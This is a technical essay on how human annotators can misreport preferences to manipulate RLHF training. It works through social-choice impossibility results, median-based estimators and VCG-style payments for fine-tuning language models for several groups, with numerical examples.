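Suppose nine of ten annotators put a weight of 1 on the first feature and ignore the rest. The tenth puts a weight of 1 on the second feature only. Response *a* has almost one unit of the first feature and nothing else. Response *b* has 0.01 of the second feature and almost one unit of the third, which might be the number of bullet points. Summed over all ten annotators, the true value is about 9 for *a* and 0.01 for *b*.

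The tenth annotator gets nothing from *a* and 0.01 from *b*, so she slightly prefers *b* and reports a weight of 9 on bullet points. With a suitable value for "almost one", this puts *b* slightly ahead, and total welfare falls from about 9 to 0.01. She gains 0.01 by lying, while each of the others loses nearly one. Making the 0.01 smaller brings total welfare arbitrarily close to zero.

This lie works only if the method lets one annotator report a preference as strong as those of the other nine combined. In the general version of the example, the honest annotators' weights sum to B, which is also the largest weight any one person may report. Capping everyone's weights at 1 would prevent this particular lie. But it would also prevent an annotator who honestly cared nine times as much as the others from reporting that, and the method was designed to take such differences into account.

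Pooled training would also have kept *a*'s score above *b*'s despite the lie. The tenth annotator picks *b* over *a* 50.2% of the time if she is honest and 99.99% of the time if she lies, while the other nine pick *a* 73% of the time. Even when she lies, *a* wins 66% of the pooled comparisons on that pair. Separate fitting turns her near-certainty into a nine-point lead for *b*, then averages it with the others' one-point leads for *a*. If she picked *b* every time, no finite weight would fit her labels best, and her influence would depend entirely on the developer's cap.

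### Claiming to be the worst off

Kleine Buening and colleagues also examine MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024. It maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator instead of the average, so one might expect it to protect people from an annotator who lies for her own benefit.

In a variant with the same two responses, annotator 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2). Response *a* is worth 1/2 to each annotator. Response *b* is worth 3/4 to annotator 1 and 3/8 to annotator 2. The method picks *a*, because the worst-off annotator gets 1/2 from it and only 3/8 from *b*. If annotator 1 again reports (1, −1), *a* appears to be worth nothing to her. She then appears worst off under *a*, so the method switches to *b*.

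Here the lie raises social welfare, measured as total utility, from 1 to 9/8, but it defeats the purpose of this method by lowering the worst-off annotator's utility from 1/2 to 3/8. The example assumes the method must choose one response. A policy that can mix them would write *b* four times in seven after the lie, and annotator 1 would still gain, with a utility of 0.64 instead of 0.50.

The proofs omit the penalty for moving away from the base model, which would make these switches less abrupt. They also assume that annotator 1 knows enough about the responses and the other annotator's weights to choose a lie that works. The examples still show that neither method is strategyproof.

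### Why a strategyproof method must lose welfare

A developer might look for a method that removes the incentive altogether. The main obstacle is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It applies to voting rules that pick a single winner without using chance, when voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

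Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to prove their Theorem 3.5, which states that any strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k. A method's *suboptimality* is the average welfare of the best policy minus that of the policy the method produces.

Their proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It gives each response its own feature, so that an annotator's weights can express any ranking. It converts each voter's ranking into weights of 1 for her first choice, just under 1 for her second, and near 0 for the rest, decreasing in her order of preference. The voting rule then picks whichever response the training method would pick with these weights. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule, because the weights preserve every voter's order.

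By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this voting rule must either be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners. Both are bad for welfare:

- Under a dictatorship, suppose the dictator ranks *a* first and *b* second, while everyone else ranks *b* first and *a* last. The method picks *a*, which has an average worth of about 1/k. Response *b* has an average worth of almost 1.
- If only two responses can ever win and there are at least four, suppose all annotators agree and rank those two last. The method then loses almost everything.

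The loss is therefore at least (k − 1)/k in one of these cases. Equivalently, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case (Corollary 3.6). This limit falls from a half with two annotators to a tenth with ten, because a dictator ignores more people as annotators are added.

### Methods that use chance

A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so the result needs to cover randomised methods as well as deterministic ones. For lotteries, the proof relies on Gibbard's later theorem. In its example, ten annotators each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. A random dictatorship never picks the shared second choice, so its average welfare is about 0.1 when it could be almost 1. Rules restricted to two fixed responses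 don't help, because with enough possible responses, those two hardly ever include the shared second choice.

The proof assumes that every other strategyproof rule is a dictatorship or a mixture of dictatorships, but a strategyproof rule can depend on a single voter's ballot without always picking her favourite. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives the example of a coin toss between her top two. If a developer applied this rule to a randomly drawn annotator's ballot, the shared second choice would win half the time, and average welfare would be 0.55.

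The published proof misses this case, but the coin-toss rule still fails in a variant of it. If the shared response is everyone's third choice, behind two personal favourites, the rule never picks it and average welfare returns to about 0.1.

A shorter argument, which isn't in the paper, gives the ratio of 1/k for lotteries as well. Suppose each of the k annotators wants a different response, values it at some tiny amount, and values all others at zero. The probabilities of these k responses add up to at most one, so at least one annotator's favourite has a probability of 1/k or less. Now suppose that annotator values her favourite at 1 instead. A strategyproof method cannot raise the probability of that response, because an annotator who valued it at the tiny amount would then gain by claiming to value it at 1. The other annotators have almost nothing at stake, so the best policy would always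 write her favourite, and the method achieves at most about 1/k of the maximum welfare.

Maskin's objection to reported utilities therefore applies to any method that gives more to people who say they care more.

### How far the bound reaches

The bound applies to the worst preferences a group of annotators could have, and a developer may never meet such a group. Using real choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated much smaller losses for random dictatorship, although their data came from many more than ten people.

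The proof also assumes that annotators can rank the responses in any order. Linear weights allow this if each response has its own feature, but a small number of shared features rules out many rankings. The theorem then no longer implies that a rule must either be dictatorial or give annotators a reason to lie. For instance, majority voting on separate queries is strategyproof when annotators' utilities add up across queries.

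The number of responses matters too. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that a majority vote between two responses is strategyproof and maximises welfare when honest reports give the worse response 0 and the better one 1. They then study larger sets of options, again scaling each voter's utilities from 0 for her least preferred option to 1 for her favourite. This scaling rules out the case where one annotator cares far more than the others.

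With three options and many voters, a strategyproof lottery that uses only rankings and consults one randomly drawn ballot guarantees at least 61% of the best possible welfare. A lottery that also uses how strongly the drawn voter feels about her second choice can guarantee more than 66%. Neither figure shrinks towards zero as voters are added, so with 1,000 annotators both lotteries do far better than the 0.1% that 1/k would suggest. Without the scaling, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than one third of the best possible welfare with three responses, by the argument about tiny and large preferences.

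They propose a rule for m options that picks an option at random three quarters of the time. Otherwise it draws a voter at random and picks one of her √m favourites. The rule guarantees at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the best welfare for any number of voters. When m is large, this is a better worst-case guarantee than random dictatorship gives, but with 10,000 options it is still less than 0.04% of the best welfare. They also prove that, with many voters, no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than a constant times m^(−2/3).

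A language model can write an enormous number of responses to most prompts, so these guarantees are of little use to a developer. A developer who wants both honest labels and high welfare has to rely on some structure in annotators' preferences.

### Whether another voting rule would help

Replacing Borda count, which rewards burying, with Copeland's rule wouldn't rule out manipulation. Copeland's rule withstood the two-label lie in the earlier four-response example, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that it isn't strategyproof when there are at least three responses and a fixed way of breaking ties.

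One annotator can manipulate the training in a small example with five annotators and three responses, *x*, *y* and *z*. Two annotators rank them *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the other three rank them *y*, *x*, *z*; *y*, *z*, *x*; and *z*, *x*, *y*. Response *x* beats each of the others by three to two, so it wins. Now suppose the annotator who ranks them *y*, *x*, *z* falsely picks *z* over *x*. Each response then wins one majority comparison and loses one. A reward model fitted to the majority labels gives all three the same score, and a policy that starts from a base model giving them equal probability produces each a third of the time. If *y* is worth 1 to her and *z* is worth 0, she gains from lying whenever *x* is worth less than 1/2.

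A maximal lottery picks a response at random, using probabilities that form an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game. Each player chooses a response, and the winner is the one whose response a randomly drawn annotator prefers. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any other lottery. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) adds that copies of an option only divide that option's probability among themselves, which would solve the problem that near-duplicates cause under Borda count.

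Developers can train towards such a lottery without a reward model that gives each response a single score. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often annotators prefer one to the other. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the aim as a policy that wins on average against any opponent, which is an equilibrium of the same game.

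But annotators can gain by lying here too. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give an example with five voters. Two rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*, two rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and one ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. One of the voters who prefers *y* instead reports *z*, *x*, *y*:

| Option | Her true ranking | Probability if she is honest | Probability after the misreport |
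|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | first | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| *z* | second | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| *x* | third | 3/5 | 1/5 |

The annotator ranks her favourite last, but its probability doesn't change. The lie moves two fifths of the probability from her least favourite to her second favourite, so she gains however strongly she prefers one option to another.

The problem extends beyond these two rules. Brandt and colleagues prove that every rule that always picks a majority winner when there is one can be manipulated if there are at least four options and an odd number of voters, five or more. They count a lie as successful if the new lottery is more likely to give the voter a better result than a worse one. With three options, a rule can avoid manipulation in this sense by picking the majority winner if there is one and otherwise choosing evenly among all three. This is of little use for language models because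 it fails with four or more options.

Some rules may still be harder to manipulate in practice. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that respect majority winners. The best test is in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), where Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting rules, with only partial information about how others would vote. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

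Borda count was highly manipulable under these conditions. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was not, although a manipulator who knew every ballot could have gained considerably by voting strategically. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) reports from the same experiment that large enough networks learned to gain from manipulation under every rule when they knew only who won each majority contest. Some rules were still harder to manipulate than Borda count, including Split Cycle, which resolves majority cycles by discarding the narrowest win in each.

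These elections are about the size of a small annotation panel, so the comparison is relevant, but each voter submitted a full ranking. Instant runoff requires annotators' first choices, which can't be recovered from shares of pairwise labels. Split Cycle requires only the majority margins, and Copeland's rule only the majority winner of each pair, so a developer with enough labels on every pair could use either. Annotators would then find it harder to work out which lie would help them, though such a lie would sometimes exist.

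## Taking the median of separately fitted annotators

The bullet-point lie worked because the method averaged the annotators' weights, so one report of 9 on a feature nobody cares about counted for as much as nine people's real preferences. A median would have ignored the lie. The median of nine zeros and a 9 is zero, and it would still be zero if the tenth annotator had reported 9,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this property in a training method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). They prove that, under certain conditions, no annotator gains much by lying and the policy comes close to the best one.

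### From labels to a policy

Each of k annotators labels n pairs, and d features describe every response. The method has four steps:

1. Fit each annotator's weights from her own labels, by finding the weights that make those labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Draw a confidence set around each fit, containing all the weights that remain plausible given her labels. The set shrinks as n grows. It is narrow for features on which her pairs differed a lot and wide for features on which they hardly differed.
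3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and take the median separately for every feature. Doing this in every possible way gives the range of plausible medians.
4. Work out each policy's lowest value under any of those medians, and choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

A policy's value under weights θ is θ·z, where z lists the policy's average amount of each feature. The last step makes the method pessimistic. Suppose the only feature is formality, which the policy can set anywhere from −1 (casual) to +1 (formal). The method chooses +1 if every plausible median is positive and −1 if every one is negative. If some are positive and others negative, it chooses 0, because any other setting could have negative value.

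### Why exaggeration doesn't help

Suppose first that data are unlimited, so that each confidence set is a single point. Three annotators put weights of 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 on formality, and the first considers reporting 1 instead:

| First annotator's report | Mean weight | Policy that follows the mean | Median weight | Policy that follows the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | −0.17 | casual | −0.3 | casual |
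| 1 | 0.10 | formal | −0.3 | casual |

If the developer uses the mean, the lie raises her utility from −0.2 to 0.2. If the developer uses the median, no report helps her, because a report above −0.3 leaves the median unchanged and a report below −0.3 lowers it.

Only the sign of the median affects the policy here, and with an odd number of annotators, this is the sign that most of them reported. With unlimited data, the method therefore takes a majority vote on each feature, much as voting by issues does on each query.

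Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each annotator her favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on the other annotators' reports. When the others report −0.3 and −0.4, the first annotator's menu contains only the casual policy. If they reported −0.3 and 0.4, her menu would contain both policies, and her honest report would get her the formal one.

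Hervé Moulin's classic 1980 result on medians concerns *single-peaked* preferences, where each voter has a favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the median can move the median only by claiming a favourite to its right, which takes the result further from what she wants. Moulin proved that if a rule uses only voters' favourite points and treats all voters alike, it is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of those points together with some points fixed in advance. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) draws the same contrast in statistics. When people supply data and each wants the estimate to land near her own value, they can manipulate the sample mean but not the sample median.

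The annotator with a weight of 0.2 wants as much formality as possible, not a median weight near 0.2. Her preference over the *amount* of formality is still single-peaked, with its peak at +1, so Moulin's argument applies to what the policy does rather than to the weights. This distinction matters when the policy can't set each feature separately.

The proof also assumes the median is one of the reported numbers. When the number of reports is even, statistical software usually averages the two middle values, which makes exaggeration effective again. With two annotators, that average is the mean. A developer can avoid this by always taking the lower of the two middle values, or always the higher.

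### The price of ignoring strength

If the three weights are 1, −0.1 and −0.1, the median is −0.1, so the policy is casual and total welfare is −0.8. A formal policy would give +0.8. Even following one annotator chosen at random would be better than using the median, with an expected total of −0.27.

A strategyproof method could hardly avoid this loss, since someone with a weight of only 0.1 could report 1 too.

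Annotators who coordinate can manipulate the majority vote by trading support. Suppose there is a second feature, humour. One annotator has a weight of 1 on formality and −0.1 on humour, another has −0.1 and 1, and a third has −0.1 on both. If all are honest, the policy is casual and humourless, and the first two annotators each get −0.9. If they both claim to want formality and humour, they win both votes and get 0.9 each. Total welfare rises from −1.6 to 1.6, because the trade reflects how strongly they feel. But if the third annotator's weights were both −2, the same trade would lower the total from 2.2 to −2.2. Strategyproofness only covers annotators who lie alone, not organised groups, which may have the strongest motive to lie.

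### How much a liar can gain with limited data

With limited data, honest labelling is only approximately the best strategy. Suppose the three annotators' weights on formality are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, and the labels determine each to within 0.25. The plausible medians then run from −0.05 to 0.45. Because this range includes both signs, the method leaves formality at 0, although two of the three annotators want more formality. If the first annotator labels as though her weight were 1, the range becomes 0.25 to 0.75, so the policy becomes formal and she gains 0.2.

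An annotator with a weight above 0.25 would have had no need to exaggerate here, because her honest labels would already have shown that her weight was positive. The margin of error therefore limits what a lie can gain. Theorem 4.1 turns this into a general bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i's gain is at most

C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the chance of failure the developer accepts when sizing the confidence sets, and C is a constant. Without the logarithm, the bound is of order κᵢ√(d/n), so the bound on an annotator's gain halves if they label four times as many pairs.

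The remaining symbol, κᵢ, measures how poorly her pairs cover the things a policy might do. Let x be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, and let Σᵢ be the average of x times its own transpose over her pairs. Then

κᵢ = the largest value, over all policies, of √(zᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z)

With a single feature, κᵢ is the largest amount of the feature that a policy can deliver, divided by the root-mean-square difference in that feature between the responses she compares. If every pair contains a fully formal response and a fully casual one, that difference is 2 and κᵢ is 0.5. If only one pair in a hundred does and the others don't differ in formality, κᵢ is 5. She cannot change κᵢ by lying, because it depends on which pairs she sees, not on how she labels them.

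Kleine Buening and colleagues find it surprising that the bound involves every policy, because guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require the data to cover only the best policy. A pessimistic method judges each policy by its lowest plausible value, which is low when the data cover the policy badly, so it avoids such policies. It then needs accurate information only about the best policy to choose that policy or one nearly as good.

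Incentives are different because honesty has to be the best strategy whatever the other annotators report, and their reports may lead to a policy far from the best one. Suppose the best policy is polite and an annotator's pairs contain almost nothing but polite responses. If the others claim to enjoy rudeness, the method has to weigh that against her dislike of it, but her labels contain little information about that dislike. Honesty would be exactly optimal if the method used her true weights, so the proof bounds her gain from lying by what she loses when the method uses estimates instead. That loss can be large for a policy her data barely cover. If honesty only had to be best when everyone else is honest, the data would need to cover only the policy that honest labels produce.

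The constant C can also be large. In the proof it grows in proportion to 2 + eˢ + e⁻ˢ, where s is the highest score an annotator can give a response. This is about 5 when s is 1 and about 150 when s is 5. Someone with very strong preferences gives the same answer nearly every time, so their labels are poor evidence of how strong those preferences are. The researchers extend the method to tasks with several steps, such as conversations that annotators compare as a whole. In these tasks s is multiplied by the number of steps, so a five-turn conversation gives a factor of about 150 even when s is 1.

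### How close the policy comes to the best

Theorem 4.2 covers social welfare. If everyone is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's suboptimality is at most

C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × coverage of the best policy

The coverage term is again √(zᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z), but z comes from the best policy only, and i is the annotator whose data cover that policy worst. The first part of the bound, of order √(d/k), accounts for the difference between the median annotator and the average one. The second, of order k√(d/n), accounts for errors in estimating the weights.

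The 1/k limit on strategyproof methods is for the worst possible preferences, so this result can look far better without contradicting it. Theorem 4.2 requires features that the policy can set independently, and it treats the annotators' weights as random draws from one population.

Even so, the first part of the bound needs a condition that is missing from the proof. The proof assumes that the population has few extreme weights (a sub-Gaussian distribution) and concludes that the median approaches the mean as annotators are added. That holds for symmetric populations but not for skewed ones. Suppose a third of the population has a weight of 1 on formality and the rest have −0.1. The mean is 0.27 and the median is −0.1, so even with a million annotators the method will almost certainly choose the casual policy. For the method to converge to the best policy, the population's median and mean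 must at least have the same sign on every feature.

This probably holds for the kidney and food choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, but it is less plausible for comparisons of language model responses, where annotators often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

The factor of k in the second part of the bound makes the guarantee worse as annotators are added, even if they all have identical preferences. With 40 annotators, cancelling this factor would take 1,600 times as many labels from each. The factor is probably a weakness of the proof rather than of the method. The proof adds up the estimation errors of all k annotators, but if no number in a list changes by more than 0.1, the median can't change by more than 0.1 either. Applying this fact to each feature replaces k with a factor that depends on the number of features and how well the data cover them. No method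 can beat the √(d/n) rate in the worst case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that annotators who play a weakly dominant strategy, meaning a report that is at least as good for them as any other whatever the others do, never reverse the sign of a weight, though they may exaggerate its size. The researchers argue that exaggeration can't make the policy worse, since it only stops estimation error from hiding which side an annotator is on. In the example with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, it raised total welfare from 0 to 0.3. But exaggeration can do harm when the median and mean weights have opposite signs. With weights of 1, −0.1 and −0.1 and the same margin of error, honest labels leave formality at 0. If the two annotators with weak preferences exaggerate, the policy becomes casual and total welfare falls from 0 to −0.8.

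### When features come as a package

All these guarantees require the attainable values of z to fill a box, meaning that the policy can combine any amount of one feature, within its limits, with any amount of the others. Annotators then in effect vote on each feature separately. Language models often don't meet this condition, because some features constrain each other. For example, a response can't be both very short and very detailed.

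Suppose that a policy can write any of those three sorts of response, or a mixture. Score detail and length as +1 or −1. All three annotators like detail and dislike length:

| Annotator | Weight on detail | Weight on length | Worth of short and vague | Worth of long and detailed | Worth of long and padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
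| Third | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Median of the honest weights | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

If everyone is honest, the medians favour short, vague responses, which two of the three annotators prefer. The first annotator prefers long, detailed ones. If she reports a weight of 1 on detail, the median on detail rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Long, detailed responses then score 0.4 under the medians and short, vague ones −0.4, so the policy switches to long, detailed responses. Her utility rises from −0.1 to 0.1, while total welfare falls from 0.3 to −0.3.

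This exaggeration would have achieved nothing in a full box. The median would have been positive for detail and negative for length whatever size she reported, and the policy would have written short, detailed responses, which all three annotators like best. When the policy can't write such responses, the method has to weigh detail against length, so both the size and the sign of each median affect the result.

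Combining the weights differently wouldn't solve the problem. Linear weights allow annotators to rank these three kinds of response in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any method that picks one of the three without randomness.

The later work by Wojtowicz and colleagues helps show how demanding the box condition is. In their framework, a model's attainable impacts form a zonotope, which is a sum of line segments, one for each query. Each segment points in the direction in which that query's two responses differ. The sum is a box aligned with the features only if each query's responses differ in only one feature, which is rare in ordinary text. Voting by issues doesn't need a box, because annotators vote on whole queries.

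They say the two papers address different parts of the problem. The median method protects a learning algorithm from manipulation of noisy labels, while their own rules combine preferences that annotators report directly. To use their rules, a developer would still have to learn how each annotator would vote on queries that annotator never labelled.

The choice of features also affects the result. If the padded responses were unavailable, detail and length would always rise together, and a developer could replace the two with a single feature. The annotators' weights on it would be 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and exaggeration would no longer help the first annotator. But no such substitution can turn three separate extremes into a box. A neural network's features are harder still because they have no obvious axes, and the feature-by-feature median, unlike the mean, depends on which axes the developer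 picks.

### Knowing who labelled what, and having enough labels

The method also assumes that rewards are linear in the features, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, and it needs enough labels from each annotator to estimate her weights. Their data on language model responses has a minimum of 20 comparisons per annotator. With d = 15 features and n = 20 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.87, before multiplying by the coverage term and the constant. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1,500 comparisons from every annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 features are enough in practice, and with 1,000 features it would take 100,000.

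A small hired team could reach the lower of these figures. If 40 contractors shared InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts equally, each would rank the responses to 825 of them. That would yield at least 4,950 comparisons per person, although comparisons from the same ranking are less informative than independent ones. Users who occasionally click on the better of two answers will fall far short of even the lower figure.

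The median method depends on knowing who wrote each label and gives every annotator equal weight, so an annotator can cheat by opening extra accounts. In the first example, the annotator who wanted formal responses could open two more accounts and report 1 from both. The five weights would then be 0.2, 1, 1, −0.3 and −0.4, with a median of 0.2, and the policy would become formal. Under pooled training, dividing the same labels among more accounts would make no difference. Requiring thousands of labels from each account would make this fraud laborious, but it would also exclude most of the people whose views the developer might want to include.

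## Charging each group for its influence on the fine-tuned model

The median stops annotators from gaining by exaggeration, but only because it ignores how strongly they feel. A developer who wants strength of feeling to count can instead charge annotators for their influence on the model. The standard charge is an *externality payment*, in which each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes everyone else. The 1/k limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved for strategyproof methods doesn't apply, because they proved it for settings where annotators care only about the policy and no money changes hands.

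Suppose three groups share one model, which will give either response X or response Y to some prompt. Group 1 values X at 5, group 2 values Y at 3, and group 3 values Y at 1. Each group values the other response at 0. The model gives X because its total value is 5, while Y's is 4. Group 1 pays 4, because without it the other groups would have got Y, which is worth a combined 4 to them. Its net gain is 1. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing, because removing either one would not change the response.

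If group 2 claims that Y is worth 5 to it, Y wins by 6 to 5. Without group 2, X would have won and been worth 5 to group 1, whereas Y is worth 1 to group 3. Group 2 pays the difference of 4 for a response worth only 3 to it. Group 1 can't gain by lying either. Its charge is 4 whenever X wins, whatever it claims, and if it claims less than 4, X loses.

This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It would also have stopped the bullet-point lie, in which one annotator gained 0.01 and nine others each lost almost 1, because she would have owed nearly 9.

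### Reporting a reward model and a headcount

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups. Its examples are departments of a firm and hospitals in the same city, which want broadly the same thing but differ in emphasis and can't each afford their own model. The groups share the cost of training, so charging them is not unusual.

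Each group i reports a reward model rmᵢ and its number of members wᵢ. It may lie about both. The reward model gives every response a score of at least zero. To put the groups on a common scale, the company requires either that each group's highest score is 1 or that its scores add up to 1. A policy's value to a member, vᵢ, is the average score of the responses it writes. The company then looks for the policy π that maximises

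Σ wᵢ vᵢ(π) − D(π, initial model)

where D is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. If D is λ times the KL divergence, the best policy has the closed form that Halpern and colleagues give, with β = 1/λ and the groups' rewards added together, each multiplied by its size.

Without a charge, groups have a reason to exaggerate. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group's true scores for the responses are all above zero and not all equal, it gains by reporting a lower score for its least favourite response. Where the scores must add up to 1, it raises its favourite's score by the same amount. Unlike underrating a rival response, this misreport benefits the group whatever the other groups report. The result assumes that the trained model gives every response a nonzero probability.

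This is because the honest policy is a compromise between the groups. At the best compromise, a small shift in one group's favour hardly changes the total, since the others' losses and any change in the penalty almost exactly offset that group's gain. But the group still receives its full gain.

A group that already scores its least favourite response at zero can't lower that score further, but Sun and colleagues show that it can usually gain by adjusting another score if the penalty is sufficiently smooth, as the KL divergence is. They give conditions for this and argue that these are very likely to hold.

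### What the payment does

In an example with two groups of one member each, group 1 scores X at 1 and Y at 0.5, and group 2 does the reverse. The initial model writes both equally often, and λ is 0.25. If both groups are honest, X and Y get the same total reward and the policy stays at 50–50. If group 1 instead reports a score of 0 for Y, the policy writes X 88% of the time.

The ordinary VCG payment counts only the other groups' losses. Here the company is also maximising a penalty term, so Sun and colleagues include that in the calculation. Write A₋ᵢ(π) for the training objective without group i's value:

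A₋ᵢ(π) = Σ wⱼ vⱼ(π) over all groups j other than i − D(π, initial model)

Group i then pays

the highest possible A₋ᵢ − A₋ᵢ(final policy)

Economists call this an affine-maximiser payment. In the example, a policy trained for group 2 alone would write Y 88% of the time. Honest participation by group 1 lowers group 2's value from 0.94 to 0.75, a loss of 0.19. But it also keeps the policy at the initial model, which saves 0.08 in penalty, so group 1 pays 0.11:

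| | Group 1 is honest | Group 1 claims Y is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 50% | 88% |
| Value to group 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Payment by group 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Value minus payment | 0.64 | 0.56 |

To see why honesty always comes out best, subtract the payment from the group's true value:

wᵢ vᵢ(final) + A₋ᵢ(final) − the highest possible A₋ᵢ

The first two terms together are the company's training objective, with group i's true preferences in it. The last term doesn't depend on what group i reports. The group therefore wants the company to maximise this objective, and the company does so if the group reports honestly. The same argument applies to lies about the group's size and about its rewards.

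The same expression shows that an honest group never loses by taking part. The final policy does at least as well on the full objective as the policy trained without the group, so after its payment the group has at least the value it would have got from that other policy, which can't be negative. In the example, group 1 ends up with 0.64, compared with 0.56 from a model trained for group 2 alone. This guarantee is stronger than the one Sun and colleagues state, that an honest group's value covers its payment. It means a group has no reason to stay out and use the finished model for free.

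The method needs an objective that adds up the groups' values. It doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator, and sometimes no payment rule can make honesty the best choice under that objective. Suppose annotator 2 gets 1/2 from response *a* and 3/8 from response *b*. If annotator 1 gets 0 from *a* and 3/4 from *b*, MaxMin picks *b*. If she instead gets 1 from *a* and 3 from *b*, annotator 2 is the worse off of the two under either response, so MaxMin picks *a*. Honesty is best for annotator 1 in the first case only if *b* costs her at most 3/4 more than *a*, and in the second only if it costs her at least 2 more, so no payment rule works for both.

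### Whether the company could charge less

Sun and colleagues prove that a company has very little freedom to choose a gentler payment that still makes honesty the best strategy. When the penalty is the KL divergence or another that makes the policy respond smoothly to the reports, every strategyproof payment equals the affine-maximiser payment plus an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

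It follows that any payment rule that never pays a group must charge each group at least the affine-maximiser payment. If honest groups must also never lose by taking part, there are always some reports by the other groups for which the rule can charge hardly more than that.

The charges may not cover the cost of training. If two groups each value X at 5 and a third values Y at 4, X would still win if either of its supporters were absent, so nobody pays anything. The company could add a fixed fee, but some groups might then be better off not taking part.

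### Errors in the reward models

The proof of truthfulness assumes that the company trains on exactly what each group reports, but in practice the company has to estimate values from samples of text. Sun and colleagues prove that if every score is off by at most ε, a group of wᵢ members gains at most 2wᵢε by lying about its reward model. With ε = 0.05 and a hundred members, that is up to 10 for the group, or 0.1 per member on a scale where the best response may be worth 1. They argue that groups will be honest if working out a good lie takes more effort than the gain is worth.

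But the bound on ε has to hold for every response the model could write, including ones unlike those the reward model was fitted to, so a realistic ε could be large.

### Tests with simulated groups

Sun and colleagues tested the payment with Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model. In one set of tests, one group wanted harmless answers and another wanted funny ones. In the other set, one group wanted faithful summaries and another wanted good ones. To save computing time, the researchers trained a separate model for each aim, blended the models in various proportions and let the company choose among the blends.

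They tested two ways for a group to lie. It could overstate its size, which requires no knowledge of the others, or subtract some of the other group's preferences from its own. Both lies increased the value a group got from the model, but the payment removed the gain in every case.

An additional test shows how much damage a lie can do without a charge. It had three groups with 4, 5 and 3 members, who cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The first group overstated its size:

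| Size reported by the first group | Its value from the model | Its payment | Value minus payment | Total value to all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| Twice the true size | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| Three times the true size | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The group almost quadruples its own value and leaves the others with nothing when it claims to be three times its size. In each row, the fourth column equals the last column minus 6.51, which is the most the other two groups could have had without the first. The payment makes the group's interest rise and fall with the total, as the algebra requires. Because the payment is certain to work once the policy is the best one available, the tests are better evidence that a group can gain by lying when it isn't charged. They don't show how real organisations would respond to such a charge.

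In a simpler simulation with five groups and ten outcomes, Sun and colleagues varied the size of the lie. Doubling a very small lie doubled the liar's gain before payment and roughly quadrupled her loss after it. She therefore loses almost nothing by exaggerating slightly. The exaggeration also does almost no harm, because her loss after payment exactly equals the drop in the training objective.

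### Models trained only to work out a bill

To find the highest possible A₋ᵢ, the company has to train a model without group i. With n groups, this takes n training runs in addition to the one for the model it releases. If the participants were 40 individual annotators, the company would have to train 41 models.

Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can look for the best A₋ᵢ among the intermediate versions it saved while training the real model. This takes no extra training, but group i's report influenced those versions, so the group could in principle lie to change them and lower its payment. The company can also train a model without group i's report and stop early, so that group i has no influence over the comparison. But the half-trained model may serve the other groups worse than the final one does, in which case the company owes group i money.

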